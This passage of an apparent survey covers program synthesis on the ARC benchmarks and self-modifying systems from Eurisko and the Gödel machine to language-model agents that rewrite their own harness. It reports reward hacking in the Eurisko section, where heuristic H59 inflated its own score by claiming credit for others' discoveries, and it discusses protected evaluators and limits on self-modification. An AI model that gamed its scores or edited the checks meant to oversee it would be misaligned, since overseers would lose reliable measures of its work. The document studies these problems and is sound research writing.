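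*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a system that tries to improve the model that writes the programs. It is unrelated to the Soar cognitive architecture. SOAR repeatedly has the model write and revise candidate programs, then trains the model on them, including the failures. A program that gives the wrong output for one task is a correct solution to a different task that has that output as its answer, so even a failed search produces correct training examples. SOAR solved 52 per cent of the public test set. It stores what it learns from one task to the next in the model's weights, not in a library of named functions.

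Jeremy Berman's two systems suggest that Python isn't always the best language for the rules. In 2024 he had a language model evolve Python programs. In 2025 he replaced them with plain English instructions, which the model tested on the examples and then revised. Some ARC rules can be described in one sentence but need a long, awkward program to carry out. The gain is hard to measure because he also switched to a newer model, but it fits Lei and colleagues' result with Python functions.

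### Programs and predictions solve different tasks

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared writing programs with predicting answers. They trained one network to write a program for each task and another to produce the answer grid directly. Both networks had the same design and learned from the same practice problems.

The two networks solved different tasks. Writing programs worked better for exact calculations and rules that combine several concepts, while direct prediction worked better for vaguer visual concepts. Together, the networks approached human performance on the original ARC. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's contest, found that the best systems of either kind scored around 40 per cent alone, and that all the top entries combined the two kinds.

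This is one of the better arguments for having more than one mechanism, because it rests on a controlled experiment. Li and colleagues used one kind of network for both mechanisms, so the experiment doesn't show that people need to design two. Their practice problems also came from variations on Python programs, so the network that predicted answers learned from programs indirectly.

Direct prediction can be very cheap. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It learned only from ARC puzzles, including the example pairs of the tasks it had to solve, and it never wrote a program. In 2025 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the contests, gave its top paper award to a paper on a tiny network that also answers directly, and second place to SOAR.

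### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in late 2026

The original benchmark is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. The scores below come from different sets of tasks, so small differences between them mean little. The public tasks are also easier to prepare for, since they may have been in language models' training data.

| System | What it produces | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost |
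|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 contest winner | Combinations of hand-written transformations | 20% | – | – |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | About 8,000 Python programs per task | 50% (public) | – | – |
| SOAR, 2025 | Programs from a model trained on its own attempts | 52% (public) | – | – |
| Berman, 2025 | Instructions in English | 79.6% | 29.4% | $8.42 and $30.40 per task |
| Vakde's transformer | Answer grids | 44% (public) | 7% | 67 cents in total for ARC-AGI-1 |
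| NVARC, 2025 contest winner | Answer grids | – | 24.0% | $0.20 per task |
| System combining several language models, early 2026 | Answers from different models | 94.5% | 72.9% | $11.40 and $38.90 per task |
| Frieder's coding agents, 2026 | Programs | – | 87.2% | 48 GPU-hours in total |

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, gives the figures for the system that combines several models. That system nearly solved ARC-AGI-1, but at a high price. The annual contest limits how much computing power an entry can use, and its prize for ARC-AGI-2 required a score of 85 per cent within that limit. The best entry in 2025 scored 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the private tasks in December 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent.

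At least one of the leading systems still writes explicit programs. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry in which several agents, all using an open language model, write and test programs for each task in separate workspaces. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The run took 12 hours on four GPUs. At a dollar per GPU-hour, that would cost $48 for all the tasks, while the system that combines several models spent almost $39 per task. This comparison excludes training costs, and Frieder had to compress a model with 176 billion weights to make it fit.

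Frieder attributes the result to the combined effect of many choices in design, training and hardware use. People made those choices, but the agents wrote the programs that solve the puzzles. The hand-written part of the system therefore now deals less with the subject matter, much as happened in image recognition. The pieces these programs share come largely from Python and the model's training, rather than from a library that grows from puzzle to puzzle, as DreamCoder's did.

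Explicit programs aren't the only way to get a high score, though. According to a table by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2025, almost the same score as a system by the start-up Poetiq that repeatedly refined another model's solutions. A general language model can reason about a puzzle in words and then print the grid, without producing a program that can be run again. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the common element a "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves a program or a model using feedback.

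Programs may matter more when a system has to act on a rule many times. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with games whose rules the player has to discover. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program and use it to plan their moves.

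## Early systems that rewrote themselves

DreamCoder adds functions to its own programming language, but the procedure that chooses them stays as its designers wrote it. A self-modifying system can change that kind of procedure too. If a change makes the system better at finding further improvements, the gains might compound, and people would have less to write. But a bad change can damage the part of the system that would have to repair it, so a lot depends on how the system decides which changes to keep.

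Three early designs handled this decision very differently:

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | How it judged a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko (begun in 1976) | Its concepts, its rules of thumb and, in principle, its control code | At first nothing, later a small protected layer | By each rule's track record, with regular corrections from its designer |
| Gödel machine (2003) | Any of its software | The hardware | By proving that the change would increase expected reward |
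| AERA (2013) | Most of its working components | The code that manages its motivations | By how well each component performed |

### Eurisko and its forerunner

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis after PUP6. He gave AM about 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to try a more general version if examples were scarce. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), AM worked its way from sets to numbers, arithmetic and primes. After about 200 discoveries, it began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

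Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets, not numbers. Adding a few new ones by hand helped slightly. In Eurisko he stored the heuristics in the same format as every other concept, so that they could examine and alter one another. Each had a "worth" between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell depending on how well it had performed.

Lenat, in *EURISKO*, a paper from 1983, describes one alteration in detail:

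1. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record, so Eurisko added this to its list of tasks.
2. H12 began with a quick test of whether it might apply, which required several conditions to hold at once. Eurisko replaced the AND between the conditions with OR, so that any one of them was enough.
3. The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before, and the test was no faster.
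4. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One ruled out replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. Another ruled out generalising the quick test at all.

Most of these new rules were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually made the rule about AND and OR permanent, along with a variant of the other rule. The original alteration was useless, but Eurisko learned something from it about how to alter heuristics.

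Eurisko did worse when it made deeper changes to itself. Lenat had also stored its control code as concepts, so that the program could rewrite the loop that chose its tasks, but its attempts to do this always caused bugs. Its changes to ordinary code went slightly better. LISP has a fast test for whether two things are the same object and a slower one for whether they have the same contents. Eurisko tried running the fast test before the slow one. This shouldn't have saved time, but it did, because of a flaw in that version of LISP, which programmers then fixed. When Eurisko replaced one test with the other in its own code, the change usually caused a bug and only occasionally improved the program.

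### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but couldn't see what was so good about it. It turned out that whenever a new conjecture had a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Hayek's agents did something similar when they could get money from nowhere. In Eurisko the problem was harder to fix, because the heuristics had access to all the code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally added a small layer of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify.

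Another heuristic was that all machine-written heuristics were bad and should be deleted. Eurisko began to apply it, and luckily this heuristic was among the first it deleted.

H59 was a short rule that Eurisko produced by altering other rules, and it survived because it scored well. The episode is good evidence that a system that can edit its own scores needs an evaluator with at least some parts it cannot change. It also shows that this kind of cheating requires little intelligence.

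### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction wargame in which players design fleets on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship has about 50 parameters and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so nobody can test every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts about the game by hand, along with a starting fleet of 20 large ships. Most human players used similar fleets, which the game's designers had calculated were the best possible.

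Eurisko altered the fleet and simulated battles between different versions. After each battle it compared the winner with the loser, proposed general rules that would have favoured the winner, and checked them against its records of earlier battles. If several rules passed, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The successful rules guided its later alterations, so Eurisko was changing part of the code that governed its own search.

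After some 10,000 battles, by Johnson's count, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, this fleet lost about 50 ships while destroying all 20 of the opponent's. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that was almost impossible to hit. The idea for it came from a simulation in which a lifeboat outlasted the rest of its fleet.

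Lenat entered the fleet in the 1981 national tournament and won, although nobody on the project had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the old designs illegal or useless. Some of Eurisko's general rules still worked, including one that recommended choosing nearly extreme values. Its new fleet was mostly fast and unarmoured, and it also won. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournament if he won a third time, so he stopped entering.

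Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in Traveller's rules. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat accepted that this had little to do with real naval warfare, but the goal was to win the tournament. The same kind of search had also found the loophole in Eurisko's scoring.

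### How much of this was Eurisko's work

Lenat reviewed the runs after about every 12 hours of machine time, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win and Eurisko with 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko generated all the unusual designs and flagged most of them as important, while he recognised the importance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

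The percentages are only an impression, since Lenat reports no run without his corrections for comparison. He also doesn't separate the benefit of the learned rules from that of simulating thousands of battles. His experiments with simulated evolution are more informative on this point. The organisms hardly improved when mutations were random, but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. One heuristic might link two changes that had previously gone well together, so that an animal got thicker fur and a thicker layer of fat in the same generation. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

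For decades, outsiders could hardly check this. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* that Lenat kept Eurisko's source code private and later said he hadn't kept a copy. After Lenat died in 2023, the password protection on his old Stanford files ended, and White_Flame found the code among them. Another programmer has since run it with almost no changes. Researchers can now study how Eurisko altered its heuristics, but repeating the Traveller search would also require the decisions Lenat made each morning.

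### Why it stalled

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown traced much of AM's success to how it represented concepts. AM edited short pieces of LISP, a language with roots in mathematics. For instance, its definition of a set of sets was a two-line program that checked whether something was a set and whether all its elements were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a list of lists, also a sensible concept. Small changes to these programs often produced meaningful mathematical concepts, so AM could make useful discoveries without much guidance. Such changes became less likely to produce meaningful concepts as AM's definitions grew to half a page.

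Heuristics were much harder to alter. Each one originally had one block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, and some of these blocks were more than a page long. A small change to a page of code usually breaks it. Over about six years, Lenat divided the blocks among dozens of smaller, labelled slots, such as one for anything a rule should print when it finished. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and the same kinds of alteration began to produce useful heuristics.

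Looks later designed MOSES around a similar requirement, that small changes to a program should have small effects. DreamCoder's library also keeps useful programs short, and does so automatically, whereas people did much of this work for Eurisko. Eurisko itself defined about one new slot for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat thought the set of slots would have to keep growing, or the system would eventually get bogged down.

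Eurisko did better in some fields than in others. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered 1,000 new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. Eleven of these were valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already explored the area too thoroughly, or that he had represented it too rigidly. Eurisko had better results with the game Traveller and with three-dimensional computer chips, where it had few or no human experts to compete with. Lenat admitted that his explanation was circular, because he had derived it from the same successes and failures it was meant to explain.

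Kenneth Haase, who was building a new version of Eurisko at MIT, thought the explanation was correct but incomplete. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), he argues that a discovery program must also be able to use its discoveries as material for the next round. AM had reached numbers through a heuristic that replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so any two lists of three items became identical and could stand for the number three. Nearly all of AM's more significant discoveries followed from this step. But the heuristic worked only on simple changes to lists, not on the numbers it had created, so AM couldn't use it to make a similar leap again. Lenat, not AM, named the new concept "numbers".

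By the end of the 1980s Lenat was emphasising prior knowledge instead. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) argues that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, and that Eurisko had only a tiny fraction of a six-year-old's knowledge. Cyc was meant to supply the rest. He expected Cyc to be learning mostly by itself from about 1994, and jokingly gave 1 September of that year as the date when machines would learn.

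These explanations are compatible, and Eurisko probably had all three problems. The one about representation has the best support, because Lenat changed the representation and the results improved. No one similarly tested whether more knowledge would have kept Eurisko going.

### The Gödel machine

Eurisko tested whether a change helped after making it, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that the change will help.

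Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer whose starting software has two parts. One part deals with the outside world, and can be any ordinary learning program. The other part searches for proofs. It has axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the goal. A typical goal is to maximise the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

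*u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]*

Here *t* is the current time, *T* is the end of the machine's lifetime, *r* is the reward at each step and *E* means the expected value. The axioms also account for the resources that computation uses, so time spent looking for proofs lowers the expected reward.

The search works roughly like this:

1. The proof searcher runs a short program that writes proofs. This program can read any part of the machine's memory, including the machine's own code.
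2. The program builds a proof by adding axioms and applying rules of inference. The instructions for doing so can't add an invalid step, so nobody has to check the proof afterwards.
3. The program also writes a candidate for the machine's new software.
4. A further instruction checks whether the last line of the proof states that the change is worthwhile. If it does, the machine switches to the new software.

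To count as worthwhile, the change must satisfy

*u(switch to the new software now) > u(keep the current software)*

The right-hand side includes everything the current software might do later, such as finding a better change. Suppose the machine would earn a total of 100 if it never changed, and 110 if it made one particular rewrite. Suppose also that the current software can be expected to find a second rewrite soon, which would raise the total to 130, and that making the first rewrite would rule out the second. Keeping the current software is then worth 130, so the machine rejects the first rewrite.

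Schmidhuber calls the machine's changes globally optimal in the sense that it can't get stuck by accepting a small improvement that blocks a larger one. But a change is optimal only relative to the axioms, the machine's resources and its initial way of searching for proofs. If the axioms are wrong about the environment, the machine can prove that a change is the best one available and still end up worse off.

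The proof searcher and the goal are also part of the software, so the machine could in principle replace them. But to replace its goal, it would first have to prove that the change scores higher under the current goal. A trick like H59's would fail this test unless it increased the reward as the axioms define it. This is much stronger protection than Eurisko had, but it doesn't help if the designers defined the reward badly.

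### Objections to waiting for a proof

The most obvious problem is the computing power needed to find a proof. Hutter's fastest algorithm also searches for proofs, but its proof searcher is fixed. A Gödel machine can improve its proof searcher and might eventually reduce the enormous constants that make Hutter's algorithm impractical. But the original searcher has to find the first improvement. It uses a version of Levin search, so its search time grows exponentially with program length, and a program that proves something about the rest of a computer's lifetime is unlikely to be short.

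The Gödel machine makes its later improvements without people, but they still have to do the demanding initial design. Designers could start with a better proof searcher, but they would have to write it. They also have to supply the axioms, which is difficult for anything as untidy as a conversation or a city street. Schmidhuber allows very weak axioms, such as that the environment follows some unknown rule that a computer could calculate. Weak axioms are more likely to be true, but they make it harder to prove that a particular change will help.

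Some good changes also have no proof. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. The machine has to ignore an improvement if the claim that it helps is one of these statements, or if the proof would take too long to find. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, because he thinks people can't do much without a proof either.

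This seems wrong as a description of engineering. People often adopt changes because they worked in tests. Google started using AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs in its data centres without a proof about their entire future. Testing can mislead, as the faulty GPU kernels showed, but it allows many useful changes that a Gödel machine would have to reject.

*Gödel Machines* offers theorems and a design, and does not report on a working machine. (The much later Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses language models, replaces the proofs with tests.)

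### AERA and growth from a seed

Schmidhuber also co-wrote a report with 12 others on a very different system, AERA, which Thórisson's group built with researchers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. In the report, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) adopt Wang's definition of intelligence, so they don't expect AERA to behave optimally, only to do its best with the knowledge and resources it has at the time.

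AERA stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. "Autocatalytic" means the system's components produce and maintain one another. "Endogenous" means its behaviour comes from its own operation and goals, so people can instruct it but can't control it directly. "Reflective" means it can inspect and rewrite its own structure.

People write only the seed of AERA, in keeping with Thórisson's case against hand-built minds. The seed contains some initial knowledge and enough instructions for the system to start learning in any of the environments it is meant for. A larger seed saves less labour, and if people have to add a lot to it for each new task, they are building the system by hand again.

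AERA's components include small predictive models. A model might link a spoken word to the action that usually follows it. AERA can use the model forwards to predict the action, or backwards to work out what to say to make the action happen. It looks for new models when a prediction fails or when it unexpectedly achieves a goal.

Suppose AERA's goal is for someone to pick up a cup, and the person does so without AERA having predicted it. AERA can create several candidate models from what happened just beforehand. One might link the action to the word "cup", another to a pointing gesture and a third to a cough. In the next few conversations, someone will probably cough without anyone then picking up a cup, so the third model will make wrong predictions and AERA can delete it.

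This test takes far less computing power than proving that a change will be beneficial for the rest of the machine's life. A model based on a coincidence can pass for a while, but AERA can correct the mistake later. Small models also make changes safer, because losing one should affect only the predictions and plans that rely on it. Eurisko's attempts to edit its main control loop, by contrast, always caused bugs.

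Nivel and colleagues exclude some parts of AERA from rewriting. The most important is the code that manages its motivations, because changing it might free the system from its designers' constraints. Lenat adopted a similar solution after H59 had already been credited with other heuristics' work, while AERA's designers planned for it from the start. People can also supply specialised devices for jobs that can be specified in advance, such as speech recognition, machine vision and motor control. The designers accept that these devices are always more efficient than a general mechanism for such jobs. So AERA still has hand-written modules at its edges, much as Wang allows in NARS.

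AERA's designers hope that systems like it will eventually control robots, cars, factories and power grids. But because AERA's behaviour depends on its experience, it may respond differently to the same situation later. The designers therefore limit it to tasks that don't require strictly predictable behaviour, which could rule out some safety-critical jobs in a power grid.

### What AERA learned from watching people

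Nivel and colleagues tested a prototype that learned to converse in real time, using speech and gestures, by observing people. In the first of two experiments, it reportedly watched a conversation for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns, and then took part without errors. In the second, it reportedly watched for about 20 hours and 8,000 turns, with a vocabulary of 100 words, and again made no errors.

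Learning from 17 turns would be remarkably fast, even with a seed that supplied some initial knowledge. But the people in the first experiment were reportedly two of AERA's developers, who would have known well what kind of behaviour it could follow. A test with strangers would be more convincing. The system was also given ready-made speech recognition, so it didn't have to learn to pick out words.

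The second experiment is better evidence because 8,000 turns allow much more variation, but it still covers a narrow kind of conversation with a very small vocabulary. AERA learned only by observation in these experiments, so they don't show that it could discover a skill by trial and error, with nobody to imitate. They also don't test the larger claim that a system can keep improving for years and across many tasks.

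The two experiments didn't establish how the required experience grows with the size of the task. If it grew in proportion to vocabulary, learning 10,000 words would take about 2,000 hours of observation, which is feasible. If it grew with the square of the vocabulary, because AERA had to learn how each word interacts with the others, it would take about 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years of continuous observation.

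## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code

AERA started from a small seed and had to learn to write its own components. A language model can already write code, so a self-modifying system built around one is much easier to start. Since 2025, researchers have built several such systems in which a model edits its own harness, the code that turns it into an agent, including the prompts, tools, memory and control flow. In the systems below, the model's weights never change.

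### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent and had it produce a family tree of modified versions. Where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required proofs, this one relies on tests. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

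1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement to the parent's harness.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten benchmark tasks. If it does well enough it tries 50 more, and on one benchmark the best agents try another 140.
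5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, and discards it otherwise. About half of the new agents passed this check.

In the first step, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

*1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)*

The first factor gives more weight to agents with high scores, and the second to agents with few children. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. One that scores 40 per cent and has no children gets about 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to choose it. Giving lower-scoring agents a chance is useful because a change that lowers the score can still lead to a better agent later. In one run, the best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

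Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The agents gave themselves a tool for replacing specific pieces of text instead of whole files. They also started to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best one. The agents found these changes without human help, though an experienced programmer could probably have suggested most of them.

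The SWE-bench figure may be somewhat too high, because it comes from tasks that the system also used to compare agents. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Some of the apparent gain probably came from picking the agent that happened to do best on those 50 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system, and compared them on the tasks that guided the search:

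| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made all the edits, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on agents getting better at modifying themselves. Removing the archive reduced the gains more. A bad change then made every later improvement harder, and the system gained three points on one benchmark and none on the other.

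A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions with no archive or with a fixed editor cost about $10,000 each. The comparison therefore gave each version the same number of rounds but not the same budget, a problem that also affected the early tests of LEGO-Prover. A larger budget might not have helped the version with a fixed editor much, though, because its gains tapered off quickly.

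Testing was probably the largest expense. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, compared with $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model. The better agents also tended to cost more to run than the original. The search raised scores and perhaps saved programmers some time, but there is no sign that it saved computing power.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that an agent good at coding will also be good at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found only weak support for this assumption. They compared the score the search used to choose each agent with how well that agent's best descendant did. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.29 when agents with more tests counted for more, and 0.41 when all agents counted equally.

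Their own system judges an agent by its whole family. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates the promise of an agent as

*tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade*

Suppose agent A passes six of ten tests, but its two children pass only four and two. Agent B passes four of ten, and its children pass six and seven. A has the higher score, but its clade (the agent and its descendants) has passed 12 of 30 tests, while B's has passed 17. The system will therefore usually choose B as the next parent, though the choice is partly random. The clade's pass rate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's performance, or 0.51 if all agents counted equally.

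The system also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. That allows roughly 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

With the same starting agent and 800 tests, the Huxley machine solved 56.7 per cent of the 60 tasks and the Darwin machine 53.3 per cent. That is a difference of two tasks, 34 against 32, which could easily be luck. The Huxley machine had a much larger advantage in processor time, using 517 hours instead of 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 instead of 2,385 on Polyglot. Some of this saving came from better scheduling, because Wang and colleagues let each processor start a new job as soon as it had finished the last one.

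They also prove that knowing exactly how well each agent's best descendant will do would be enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine in this setting. But the proof assumes that the original machine can search for proofs without using any resources, and the resources needed for that search were the main obstacle to building one.

### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin machine's agents can edit their tools and prompts, but not the step that generates their instructions on what to improve. People wrote that step for coding, and it is of little use for anything else. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step editable too. A hyperagent has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can modify both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent's prompt was simply an instruction to modify any part of the code.

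One of the tasks was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. Another was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking forwards, while the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times, for 100 rounds, and report the median score on the final tests:

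| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin machine customised by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing hand-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent's score of zero on paper reviews is misleading. Its answers weren't in the format the scoring program required, so part of the early gain came just from learning the format. With only two possible answers, guessing would get about half of them right. One later version accepted 99 per cent of the papers and was right 49 per cent of the time. The gain over guessing is about 20 points, which is still worthwhile but much smaller than the 71-point gain over zero.

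Hyperagents also had higher medians than the customised Darwin machine, but the difference was not statistically significant. Five runs are too few to show that the two methods are equally good. With five pairs of results, the exact form of the test that Zhang and colleagues used can reach the usual 5 per cent level only if one method does better in every pair. The safer conclusion is that hyperagents did about as well as the customised system without being customised.

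The robot results suggest one advantage of hyperagents. The existing solution rewarded height alone, which made the robot stand as tall as it could. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump, which gets the body higher. The customised Darwin machine often wrote rewards that only made it stand.

The meta agents also wrote tools for their own use, including a record of scores over time and a file of notes. In one note, a meta agent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, version 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine their strengths. Eurisko also drew lessons from failed changes, but it had to express them as new heuristics, whereas a language model can write them in ordinary English.

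### Whether better improvers keep improving

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvement procedure itself had got better by moving it to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agents and gave each 50 rounds to improve a task agent. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0. Hyperagents from the earlier runs achieved 0.630, and transferring only their meta agents gave 0.620, so the benefit came almost entirely from the improvement procedure.

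The starting agent had trouble with the answer format here too, which again exaggerates the gain. But the original meta agent usually failed to fix even this problem in 50 rounds, so the later meta agents had clearly become more capable.

Their advantage mostly disappeared in a longer experiment. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those from earlier runs reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, not a significant difference. If improvements to the improvement procedure compounded strongly, an early lead should grow. High scores are harder to improve, so the experiment doesn't rule out compounding, but it gives little evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement.

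People still wrote a good deal of the system. In the main experiments, agents couldn't change:

- the evaluator
- the tasks and data
- the language model
- the number of rounds
- the rule for choosing parents

A fixed evaluator makes runs comparable. It also prevents tricks like the one in Eurisko, where the heuristic H59 added its name to other heuristics' discoveries, but it can't stop an agent from finding a flaw in the test itself.

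In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which began as random selection. In every run, the agents soon rediscovered a standard formula that balances high scores against options the search has rarely tried. With their own rules, the agents averaged 0.491 across paper review and robot rewards, compared with 0.428 with random selection and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of these differences was significant, so it is unclear whether the agents' rules were worse than the hand-written one, but there is no sign that they were better.

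A 100-round run on paper review and robot rewards used about 83.6 million tokens, 33 million for editing and 50.6 million for testing. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $420. This is far less than the Darwin machine's run on SWE-bench, mainly because these tasks are short. Testing an agent on 100 papers took only half a million tokens.

### Evaluators that evolve too

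A fixed evaluator is a bigger problem when nobody has a good one. A programmer can test code by running it, but there is no such test for a scientific paper. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, evolve the evaluators along with the agents. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. Their system works in periods:

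1. During each period, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, the system evolves rival evaluators and tests them on cases with known answers, such as real decisions on conference papers.
3. At the end of the period, the best rival takes over if it did better than the current evaluator.
4. The system deletes all the scores that depended on the old evaluator, and rescores old agents only when the search returns to them.

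The third step relies on estimates of each evaluator's accuracy. If each estimate is within two percentage points of the true value, a replacement can be at most four points worse than the evaluator it replaces. The last step keeps the system from mixing a lenient evaluator's scores with a strict one's. When Iacob and colleagues left this step out, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents.

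Paper reviewing shows why a known set of answers may not be enough. A reviewer that had evolved on human-written papers accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The Red Queen system therefore collected the machine-written papers that one reviewer had accepted, and gave later reviewers credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted human and machine-written papers at similar rates. It was less accurate on the human papers than the lenient reviewer, but got 80 per cent of them right.

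The system that wrote papers also seemed to improve. With similar resources for the search, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8 per cent of its papers, compared with 21.8 per cent for a system with a fixed evaluator. One of the four came from the Red Queen system, and no human reviewer read the papers. The strictest reviewer accepted only 2 per cent, up from 1 per cent. It is hard to tell whether the papers got better or only became more likely to satisfy automated reviewers.

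The coding result is more convincing because tests decided the final score. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests during the search. The best agent passed 82.1 per cent of tasks it hadn't seen, compared with 75.0 per cent for a similar system that used only the tests. About 83 per cent of the accepted edits changed code that the programmer and the reviewer shared, so work on one role often affected the other.

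### Does the evaluator decide how far a system gets?

Chen and colleagues, whose survey linked larger gains to more reliable evaluators, rank evaluators in four levels:

1. formal verifiers, such as programs that check proofs
2. tests that run the code
3. learned judges, such as a language model that grades answers
4. a model's own confidence in its answer

They present the link between these levels and the size of the gains as a pattern in the literature, "not a measured law". One experiment they cite supports it. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, with no outside information. The amount they changed per round fell by 55 per cent, and the revisions mostly reworded what was already there. A single outside check in the third round got the models making progress again.

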